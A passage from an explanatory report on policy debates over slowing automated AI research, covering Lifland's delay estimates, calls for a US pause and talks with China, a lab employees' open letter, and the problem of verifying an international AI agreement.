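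Others think that only an international agreement would be enough. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slower progress. The American lead is far shorter than that. He estimates that applying Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has promised to try would delay it by about two weeks.

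The dispute depends on the purpose of the limit. A two-month delay is much shorter than a seven-month lead, so distillation is unlikely to undo it, but it also gains very little time. A five-year delay would gain a lot, but in the model even the most dependent follower, with all copying cut off and a gap of 5 points, catches up in two and a half years. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. If talks failed, Lifland would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead and look for ways to slow China down.

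According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the open letter from laboratory employees is based on a similar belief that no company or country can slow things down alone. An agreement would also remove most of the distillation problem, because the developers most able to build on copied skill would be under the same limit.

Verification is the main obstacle. Amodei compares his speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Sinha replies that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. He notes that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere left out underground tests because other countries could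 not detect them from a distance. A treaty on AI might similarly have to set limits on things inspectors can count, such as chips and large training runs. Scher and colleagues make verification a central part of their draft agreement for this reason, and they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.
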